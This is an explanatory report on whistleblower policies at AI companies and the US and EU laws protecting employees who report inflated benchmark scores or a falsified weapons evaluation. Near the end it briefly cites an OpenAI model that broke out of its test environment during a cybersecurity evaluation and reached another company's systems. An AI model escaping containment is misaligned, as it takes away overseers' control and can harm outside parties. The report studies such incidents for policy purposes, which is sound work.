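The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 aspects of its reporting policy. In July 2026 Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Meta had scored only 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Some of Meta's rise probably reflects better information, because it answered the 2026 survey but not the earlier one.

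The differences between the top three companies are too small to mean much, and at least one score looks wrong. The institute gave OpenAI 0 on whether anonymous reporters and investigators can exchange messages, although OpenAI states in its policy that its hotline allows this. A high score can also be based on a company's own description. In 2025 Anthropic told the institute that it broadly protected disclosures to outsiders, and it got 10 for protecting disclosures to the media. In 2026, when the institute assessed the published policy, Anthropic got 0.

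AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in more detail. It had sent the company 13 recommendations on the previous version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them, though OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. Investigators now have deadlines, and the compliance team has taken over a central role from the legal department. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier arrangement because the legal department would also have to defend the company.

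AIWI still sees no independent appeal and no clear statement that an employee could enforce the promises in court. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", which means a company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law or contract prevents it. AIWI also says that OpenAI doesn't commit to the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires for certain reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This requirement may help explain why several companies have recently put more in writing.

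None of the five companies publishes figures on how many reports it received, how many proved correct or what happened to the people who made them. But AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Without such figures, an engineer who reads OpenAI's 13-page policy can't tell whether anyone has used it successfully.

### Whether staff trust the channels

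There is little evidence on how AI companies treat employees who raise concerns. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that a "large share" didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. One person in its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using the official channels. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took the training on how to report wrongdoing.

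These accounts are plausible, but AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it recruited them. Employees with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, and AIWI campaigns for stronger protections. The interviews help explain why someone might stay silent, but they can't establish how many people do.

A larger survey may eventually help. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is responding, asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, so the results may not show, for example, whether OpenAI's staff trust their hotline more than Meta's staff trust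 theirs.

Participants don't have to name their employer, which makes it safer to respond but harder to check who they are. The privacy notice may also put off the people AIWI most needs to hear from, because AIWI promises "no metadata collection" and then explains that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch false responses.

Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist, interviewed AI engineers about ethics and found that many knew about the risks but worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* calls the result "compliance theatre", in which organisations advertise ethical commitments without consistently acting on them. Her study wasn't specifically about the leading AI companies, but an engineer who expects raising an ethical problem to hurt their career would probably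 expect the same from accusing their team of cheating on a benchmark.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million.

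OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2024 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat could have kept people quiet.

Kokotajlo wanted to warn people about the dangers of advanced AI, but a general promise not to criticise a company also covers criticism of its benchmark scores. A former employee who had signed one would have taken a similar risk by saying publicly that a score was false, with less reason to take it. Someone might give up $2 million to warn of a catastrophe, but probably wouldn't to correct a coding score. These agreements may therefore have suppressed more complaints about benchmarks than about safety, though nobody has evidence of this.

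In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, they argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

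Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for offering few details. The complaint is fair because readers couldn't check a general charge of recklessness. But the signatories' main grievance was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, so their vagueness doesn't count much against them. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, which it says it introduced in April 2024, but the signatories wanted an independent channel rather than one that reports to the company.

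The letter's argument about unregulated risks applies only partly to benchmarks. A company that trains on a test set and advertises the score to customers may well be breaking the law. But if it trains on exercises that closely resemble the test and doesn't disclose this, an employee may think the score misleading without being able to point to any rule it has broken.

In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that staff could face penalties for taking concerns to federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI says publicly that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the SEC.

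The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* confirms that OpenAI has dropped the equity condition. In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except where it and an employee had each promised not to criticise the other. It also said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public statements but not reports to regulators. Anthropic stopped using non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, and said in the survey that none of its agreements would deter people from disclosing safety concerns. The survey question covered only safety and risk, so neither answer shows what a former employee may say about a model's mathematics score.

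Meta still enforces non-disparagement agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, signed one when she left and later published a memoir critical of the company. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, for breaking the agreement. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a score of 0 on whether it exempts safety reports from these agreements.

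Her case had nothing to do with Llama, and it isn't known whether members of the Llama team signed similar agreements. If they did, they would have had a good reason to speak anonymously. LeCun spoke about Llama 4 under his own name, but a famous scientist starting his own company has less to lose by annoying an employer than a junior engineer does.

### Dismissals and resignations

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. She had objected to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and had raised concerns about child safety weeks earlier. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

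Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, although they concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation. The timing is suspicious but not conclusive. An executive who assesses new products will often have objected to something recently, so an honest dismissal could easily follow an objection. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know when the discrimination complaint arose and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints.

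Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, has sued the company in California. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims that he repeatedly complained to supervisors about neglected safety work and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. The complaint gives only his side. If his account is right, complaining to supervisors, the most ordinary route, failed before he could reach senior management. xAI's written promise to protect people who report breaches of the framework appears in a version dated three months after he left.

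Google has faced several claims that it punished employees for raising concerns. An AI engineer at DeepMind told a UK employment tribunal that the company had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for his opinions. In another case, a sales employee said that Google had made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. Google had dismissed the manager, but a judge rejected all three of her claims, including one for whistleblowing. Employees can be right about misconduct and still fail to prove that their employer punished them for reporting it.

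The dispute closest to evaluation integrity is probably Timnit Gebru's earlier one with Google, where she studied the ethics of AI. Her manager had approved a research paper of hers before executives blocked its publication. AIWI writes that Google pushed her out, while Google maintained that she had resigned. The dispute was about whether Google would let researchers publish an unwelcome finding, not about a falsified score, but an engineer who wanted to publish a model's disappointing results might meet similar resistance.

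Gebru is one of six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI has compared. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed each time. This is mildly encouraging, but AIWI could include only people whose names had become public. The sample therefore leaves out people who complained internally, got nowhere and gave up, as well as people whose managers promptly fixed the problem.

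David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. He said the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, October 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*).

Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture but did not accuse the company of falsifying results. He was in a good position to notice if someone had doctored a safety test, so such an accusation from him would deserve a lot of weight. The lack of one is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, because he may not have seen every test and his confidentiality obligations may limit what he can say. He worked on safety reports, so his resignation also has little bearing on whether OpenAI's advertised coding and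 mathematics scores are accurate.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to restrict what employees disclose. An engineer who leaks a data manifest to expose one contaminated file also tells competitors what else is in the training data. A leaked safety report might explain how to get a model's help with a weapon, and publishing the questions from a secret test would ruin the test.

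Public accusations can also hurt innocent colleagues. The letter about Huawei's Pangu models named the head of the accused group, and readers can't tell how much of the letter is true. If an engineer sees a score jump and wrongly concludes that a colleague trained the model on the test set, an internal investigator could find the real cause in the logs without anyone publishing the colleague's name.

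The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly endorsed one such law, SB 53, in September 2025.

Trade secrets are a poor argument against protecting reports to regulators, mainly because an employee can make such a report without publishing anything. Regulators already handle confidential business information, and an official could read a company's data manifest without giving it to a competitor. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it lets staff contact government agencies without its permission. Trade secrets are still a reasonable argument against letting employees give journalists whatever they like.

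Reporting to a regulator in confidence works less well for benchmarks than for safety. A regulator that learns a model is dangerous may be able to act before anyone gets hurt, but customers will go on relying on a false coding score until the regulator says something publicly. An employee could often correct the record without giving away anything valuable, for instance by revealing that the advertised score came from a version the company never released, but the company might still treat that fact as confidential.

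Secrecy about the reporting policies themselves is harder to defend. AIWI points out that a description of who may report and who will investigate contains no trade secrets. The Information reports that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which it doesn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

### Independent help

AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. The lawyer can check their contract, severance terms and share agreements, and work out which laws apply. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, tells people to avoid internal channels in general, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. This advice seems too cautious for minor problems. An engineer who only wonders whether a file contains test questions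 should probably ask the person who made it.

Legal advice is most useful before an engineer collects any evidence. Training logs and data manifests would be the best proof of a doctored score, but OpenAI lists taking documents out of its systems as theft unless the law protects the removal. An engineer who copies a log to a personal laptop could give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss them, even if the log proves the accusation. A lawyer may be able to suggest a safer alternative, such as writing down what the log contains and where an investigator could find it.

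AIWI offers to connect insiders with nonprofits and pro bono lawyers, and it gives grants for whistleblowers' defence. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. These groups developed their services mainly with public harm in mind. They would presumably help someone who had seen a colleague falsify a weapons test, but it is less clear that they would spend scarce money on a case about a false coding score.

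AIWI's Third Opinion service may be the most useful for doubts about a benchmark. It lets an insider anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. An engineer could ask, for example, what innocent changes might explain a sudden jump in a score. The expert couldn't confirm the cause without the logs, but the engineer would know what to look for before accusing anyone.

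## What the law protects

Suppose an engineer in California works on post-training at an AI company. Her manager tells her to add a coding benchmark's 1,000 test questions and their answers to the training data. The company then advertises a score of 92%, although the model would have scored about 78% without them. The engineer reports this, and three weeks later the company dismisses her.

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Each statute protects only certain reports to certain people. An employee may be protected when complaining to the state attorney general but not when making the same complaint to a journalist.

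### Whether an inflated score breaks a law

Most whistleblower statutes protect reports of illegal conduct, so whether they protect an engineer who reports benchmark tuning depends on whether the company broke a law. No US statute specifically forbids training on a benchmark. The most likely violation is advertising the resulting scores. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and California has its own laws against false advertising.

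An advertisement can deceive people through what it implies, even if the company can truthfully reply that the model did score 92%. Customers take a coding score as a sign of how the model will handle code it hasn't seen, and the company knew that this score didn't show that. The argument is strong when a company has trained on the test itself, but much weaker for practices that most people in the field accept.

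In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general text had found an accuracy of only 53%, and that the underlying model was suited to academic writing. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The alleged conduct resembles that of a developer who overfits a model to a benchmark and presents the score as general ability. The case is a modest precedent, because no court ruled on it and the 45-point gap is far larger than those in most benchmark disputes.

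The FTC Act does not bar employers from firing or otherwise punishing employees who report deception, so the engineer needs a different statute that protects people who report FTC Act violations.

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is disclosing a violation of a state or federal law. An engineer who reports an advertisement as illegal could therefore win a retaliation claim even if the advertisement turns out to be legal, as long as her belief was reasonable.

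An employee can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Complaining to the manager who ordered the conduct also counts. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the law protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation.

The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law. This protection is less certain to help the engineer if she refuses at the start, because adding the questions to the training data is not illegal in itself. She would have to argue that she was refusing to help produce a false advertisement. A message from her manager linking the new data to the launch announcement would make her argument much easier.

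Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe a California rule that presumes retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report. The company can try to rebut this, for example by producing a redundancy plan that named the employee before she complained. Once she has shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can get her job back, recover lost pay and legal costs, and receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

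Section 1102.5 protects employees, so the contractors on Outlier who received instructions about xAI's leaderboard rank would first have had to show that they legally counted as employees. The section also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press.

### When investors rely on the score

A false score can also mislead people who buy a developer's shares. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The law already covered employees of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and it began to cover Anthropic's employees when the company listed its shares in November 2026.

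The law covers reports of securities fraud, but a false statement is securities fraud only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so one inflated coding score might make little difference to its shareholders. Anthropic's main business is selling access to its models, so its shareholders would have more reason to care. A false score in the prospectus for a share sale would be especially serious, because buyers of those shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

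The engineer may not need to mention shareholders. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects reports of wire fraud, which covers schemes that use electronic communications to cheat people of money. A federal appeals court held in *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013) that the reported fraud doesn't have to be against shareholders. If the company knowingly used a false score to sell subscriptions online, she could reasonably describe that as wire fraud against customers.

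An employee would have only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses such as legal costs. The department has sometimes read the law narrowly. Gitau and colleagues report that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors.

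The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money but has a stricter condition. It gives employees who suffer retaliation twice their lost pay and lets them go straight to court. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. If the engineer tells only her company's compliance line and is fired the next day, she can't use Dodd-Frank. She would have been safer contacting the SEC first, or at the same time, even though many companies encourage employees to start internally.

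Dodd-Frank can also protect employees of private companies, because the securities laws apply to private share sales. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought cases against the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up. They alleged that he had told investors the app completed purchases using AI when people in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing the work. Dodd-Frank could therefore protect an engineer who reported to the SEC that her start-up had shown investors an inflated benchmark score, although Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't cover her.

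SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to hinder anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues point out that a company can break this rule even if its agreement never stopped anyone from reporting. The rule doesn't cover conversations with journalists or customers.

#### When the government is the customer

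If the company used the inflated score to win a federal contract, the engineer might have a stronger case under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. The act protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop such fraud, and entitles them to twice their back pay if the company retaliates. She could also sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. She would have to show that the score mattered to the purchase, which would be easier if the agency had asked for it in its tender.

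A separate law protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing connected with a contract. Congress has been considering a wider version, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which was on the House's floor list for November 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America.

### When the test measures a danger

Now suppose the benchmark tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The manager wants a low score this time, so he tells the engineer to train the model to refuse the benchmark's 300 questions. The model still answers equally dangerous questions that aren't on the test. The company reports that the model lacks the capability and releases it without extra safeguards.

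California's SB 53 was written for situations like this. The law, as recorded in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

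The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a false coding score could reduce a company's market value by $2 billion without meeting the definition.

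A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The company in the example has probably broken the first rule and may well have broken the second. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect a company that honestly underestimated its model after running too few tests. It seems very unlikely to protect a company that trained its model to fail.

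The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That amount is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that the company falsified a weapons test might do more damage.

#### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths caused by a model that has escaped control. A scientist who runs the weapons test would probably qualify, but an engineer who normally improves the model's coding probably wouldn't, even if she received the instruction.

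A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The report must concern either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law for protecting safety disclosures only when they concern catastrophic risk. Their criticism is right about reports of danger, but a covered employee can also report a false statement as a violation of the transparency rules, without showing that the model is dangerous.

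SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on reports, but only to covered employees. Every quarter, these developers must also share each report with their directors and senior officers, except anyone accused in it. If a developer retaliates, a court can award legal fees and temporarily block the punishment while the case continues. In deciding whether to block it, the court must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up.

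In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The objection to narrow eligibility is a good one, because anyone who handles training data may come across a doctored test, and the people whose job is to assess risk may be the ones doctoring it. Narrow eligibility also leaves employees unsure whether they are covered before they report, and they could lose their jobs if they guess wrong.

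But "illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' rights under Section 1102.5, including the right to report violations of SB 53 itself. The post-training engineer could report the false weapons result under that section and keep most of the protection, though she would lose the guaranteed anonymous channel and the monthly updates.

The narrow definition matters much more when the company hasn't broken any law. Suppose the engineer discovers that the model gives dangerous help with weapons, and the company has honestly described the risk and followed a weak framework. A covered employee would still be protected for reporting the danger. The engineer couldn't rely on Section 1102.5, because she would have no violation to report.

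### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have laws like SB 53, so a false statement about a weapons test could violate state law there too. Engineers in both states can seek protection against dismissal under general whistleblower laws, which cover far more people than SB 53 does.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees, as well as many independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or a likely cover-up. A worker who wins a claim can get reinstatement, lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

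Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct. Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025, when an amendment to its Whistleblower Act extended protection to reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety.

These laws would protect a report about the weapons test even if the company had broken no rule. They don't help an employee report the coding score, because an overrated programming assistant isn't usually a danger to public safety. But if a company trained on the questions in a medical benchmark and a hospital then relied on the score to choose a diagnostic model, an engineer could reasonably argue that patients were in specific danger.

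### Showing the evidence to the authorities

The engineer's best evidence is probably the list of training files, which the company would consider a trade secret. Federal law gives her immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if she discloses the list in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She is also immune if she includes the list in a court filing made under seal.

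The federal immunity provision doesn't allow an employee to break into a system or open files without authorisation to get evidence. It also doesn't mention dangers that aren't illegal. An employee in New York might therefore be protected from dismissal for reporting a lawful but dangerous practice, yet have no clear federal immunity for disclosing the confidential data she attached to her report.

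California's SB 53 gives company secrets some protection after a report arrives. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports to other agencies. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports. These summaries may eventually show how often people use the law, but not how many employees wanted to report something and didn't qualify.

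### The European Union

An engineer in the EU would have broader protection. The Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of certain breaches through their work. Since August 2, 2026, it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

She could report within the company or go straight to a public authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, about eight months before this protection began. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language.

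The engineer could clearly report the doctored weapons test, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks and document the results. The coding score is less clear. Developers must keep technical documentation describing their training data and how they selected it, so if the company left out the benchmark questions, she could report the omission as a breach. A false score in an advertisement aimed at consumers could also violate EU consumer law, which the directive covers separately, but this might not help her if the company sold the model only to other businesses.

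The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the accuracy rule, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The protection against retaliation has already begun, but employees have less to report because they can't report a breach of a duty that doesn't apply yet.

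If an employee loses her job after a report, the employer must prove that it dismissed her for another reason. The directive also protects people who go public, but usually only if they have reported to an authority that failed to act in time, or have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that an official report would be useless. So she couldn't safely begin with an anonymous forum post about an ordinary coding score.

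### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. He had written to OpenAI's chief executive the year before about the company's allegedly illegal confidentiality agreements, according to his office. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying that too many people in AI "feel they're unable to speak up when they see something wrong".

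According to Legisletter's summary of *S. 1792*, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

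Advertising the coding score could qualify as an AI violation under the bill. The FTC Act is a federal law, so an engineer who reasonably believed that the advertising broke it would have a good case for protection. That protection would matter most in states without a law like California's. The bill wouldn't cover an advertisement that violated only state consumer law, but the same advertisement would often violate the FTC Act too.

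The engineer could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, the US attorney general or a supervisor who could investigate. If the company retaliated, she would complain first to the Department of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, she could take the case before a jury in federal court. She would usually have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley, and no employment contract could force her into private arbitration first.

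Under the bill, a dismissed engineer could get her job back, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. But the bill doesn't say whether back pay includes company shares, which are a large part of what AI engineers earn. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay received half of it in shares and was out of work for a year, doubling only her salary would give her about $557,000, while doubling her total pay would give her about $1.1 million. The smaller award would replace one year's total pay but would not cover shares she was due to receive later and lost when she was dismissed.

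#### Gaps that advocates want Congress to close

Gitau and colleagues, who work with AIWI and another group that supports the bill, want protection to cover people at outside evaluation organisations. These researchers may see a developer report only its favourable results or set up a test so that a model will do badly. But they don't work for the developer, and the bill may not protect them against it if it has no paid contract with their employer. They might be more willing than staff to expose a misleading score, because the developer doesn't pay their salaries.

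The bill also doesn't expressly protect someone who refuses an illegal instruction. If the engineer declined to add the test questions, she could be in a weaker position than if she had added them and then reported it. California already protects such refusals, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to do the same.

They would also add protection for engineers whose visas depend on their employer, a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, and fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. The visa protection matters because an engineer who could win double back pay in three years might still have to leave the country within months of losing her job.

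#### The defence bill

The proposal has made little progress as a separate bill. Legisletter recorded it as still in committee in June 2026, with six cosponsors from both parties and no new ones for 258 days. Its supporters tried to attach similar protections to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists the amendment, by Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, among more than 230 others. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means senators had not rejected it and could call it up later.

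On December 8, congressional negotiators released the text of a final defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of the committee's version of June 16 and the version the House passed on July 22. The committee finished its version eight days before Grassley and Coons filed their amendment, so the whistleblower protections could have entered the final bill only through the House or the negotiations. This is possible because negotiators often add unrelated measures. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a division about forests. But Congress had not enacted the protections by December 8, so employees could not yet rely on them.

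The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also contains whistleblower protections. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the current proposals.

### The dispute over dangers that aren't illegal

The main disagreement is over whether the law should protect employees who report something dangerous but lawful. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected her. She would have had to identify which law the company was about to break,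 even though the useful information was that the test environment wasn't secure.

Advocates also point out that federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger," so courts have had time to work out what the phrase means. A report that a specific model can escape its test environment would probably qualify, but a vague feeling that AI is moving too fast would not.

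The opposing worry is that this standard will be harder to apply to AI than to a faulty bridge. Experts disagree about how dangerous current models are, and competent engineers can interpret the same test result differently. A company might not know which internal arguments counted as protected reports. It could hesitate to dismiss an underperforming employee who had recently raised a safety concern, particularly if Congress adopted the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose.

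The bill also vaguely protects reports that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, without defining an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues fear that employers could defend almost any response as appropriate. Employers could just as easily fear that a jury would find a reasonable response inadequate years later. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would make the rule clearer for both sides, though it would also protect an employee who reported a danger that the company was already handling well.

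Companies also worry about losing secrets, which is a better argument against public disclosure than against confidential reports to officials. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the technology trade group TechNet and at least one other industry association opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, though their objections covered the whole bill, not just its whistleblower rules.

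Gitau and colleagues propose protecting employees who go public if official channels have failed, the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believes that reporting officially would be futile. The last condition is rather broad, since a distrustful employee could believe this about almost any agency. Federal employees already have some protection for direct public disclosure, although Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights.

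There is a good case for protecting confidential reports to officials about specific dangers, even when no law has been broken. The time a company loses to a mistaken report is a smaller harm than the deaths that could follow from a suppressed one.

### Which inflated scores an employee could safely report

Changing the standard from illegality to danger would barely help an employee who objects to a false coding score. She would still have to connect the score to false advertising, fraud or some other violation. How easily she could do that depends on how the company got the score.

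The easiest case is a company that trains on the test and advertises the result as evidence of general ability. Paraphrasing the questions first shouldn't make much difference if the company did it to hide what they were. Accidental contamination could also become a violation if the company discovers it and keeps advertising the score, because it can no longer say that it didn't know.

An employee would have a plausible case if the company used different models for different benchmarks and advertised all the scores under one name, as LeCun suggested Meta had done with Llama 4. Customers would naturally assume that they could buy one model with all those abilities. The case would be much weaker for the Chatbot Arena score, because Meta disclosed on release day that it came from an experimental version.

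Training on thousands of similar exercises, or choosing the best of 27 versions, would be difficult to report safely. Both practices are common, and no US law clearly requires a company to disclose them. Even if an engineer was right that customers would think differently about the score if they knew, a court could decide that she had no reasonable basis for believing that the company had broken the law, and Section 1102.5 would then not protect her.

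The anonymous Llama 4 post would have been a poor way to get legal protection, even if everything in it was true. The poster described only a suggestion, which is not in itself a false advertisement, and none of the US laws discussed here clearly protects publishing an accusation on a forum. The poster also reported having already resigned. Reinstatement and back pay are remedies for what an employer does to an employee, so someone who leaves voluntarily usually has much less to claim. A court may treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer made the job intolerable, but an instruction to do something dishonest might not be enough.

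The table applies if the company trained on the test and advertised the coding score, or falsified the weapons result and used it to justify a release.

| Law | False coding score | Falsified weapons test | Who can receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Probably protected, as false advertising | Protected if it breaks SB 53 or another law | Government, managers, internal investigators | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty up to $10,000 |
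| California SB 53 | No | Yes, for covered employees | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court order, legal fees, remedies under other laws |
| New York and Illinois general laws | Probably, if it breaks a law | Yes, as a violation or a specific danger | Employer, public authorities | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalties |
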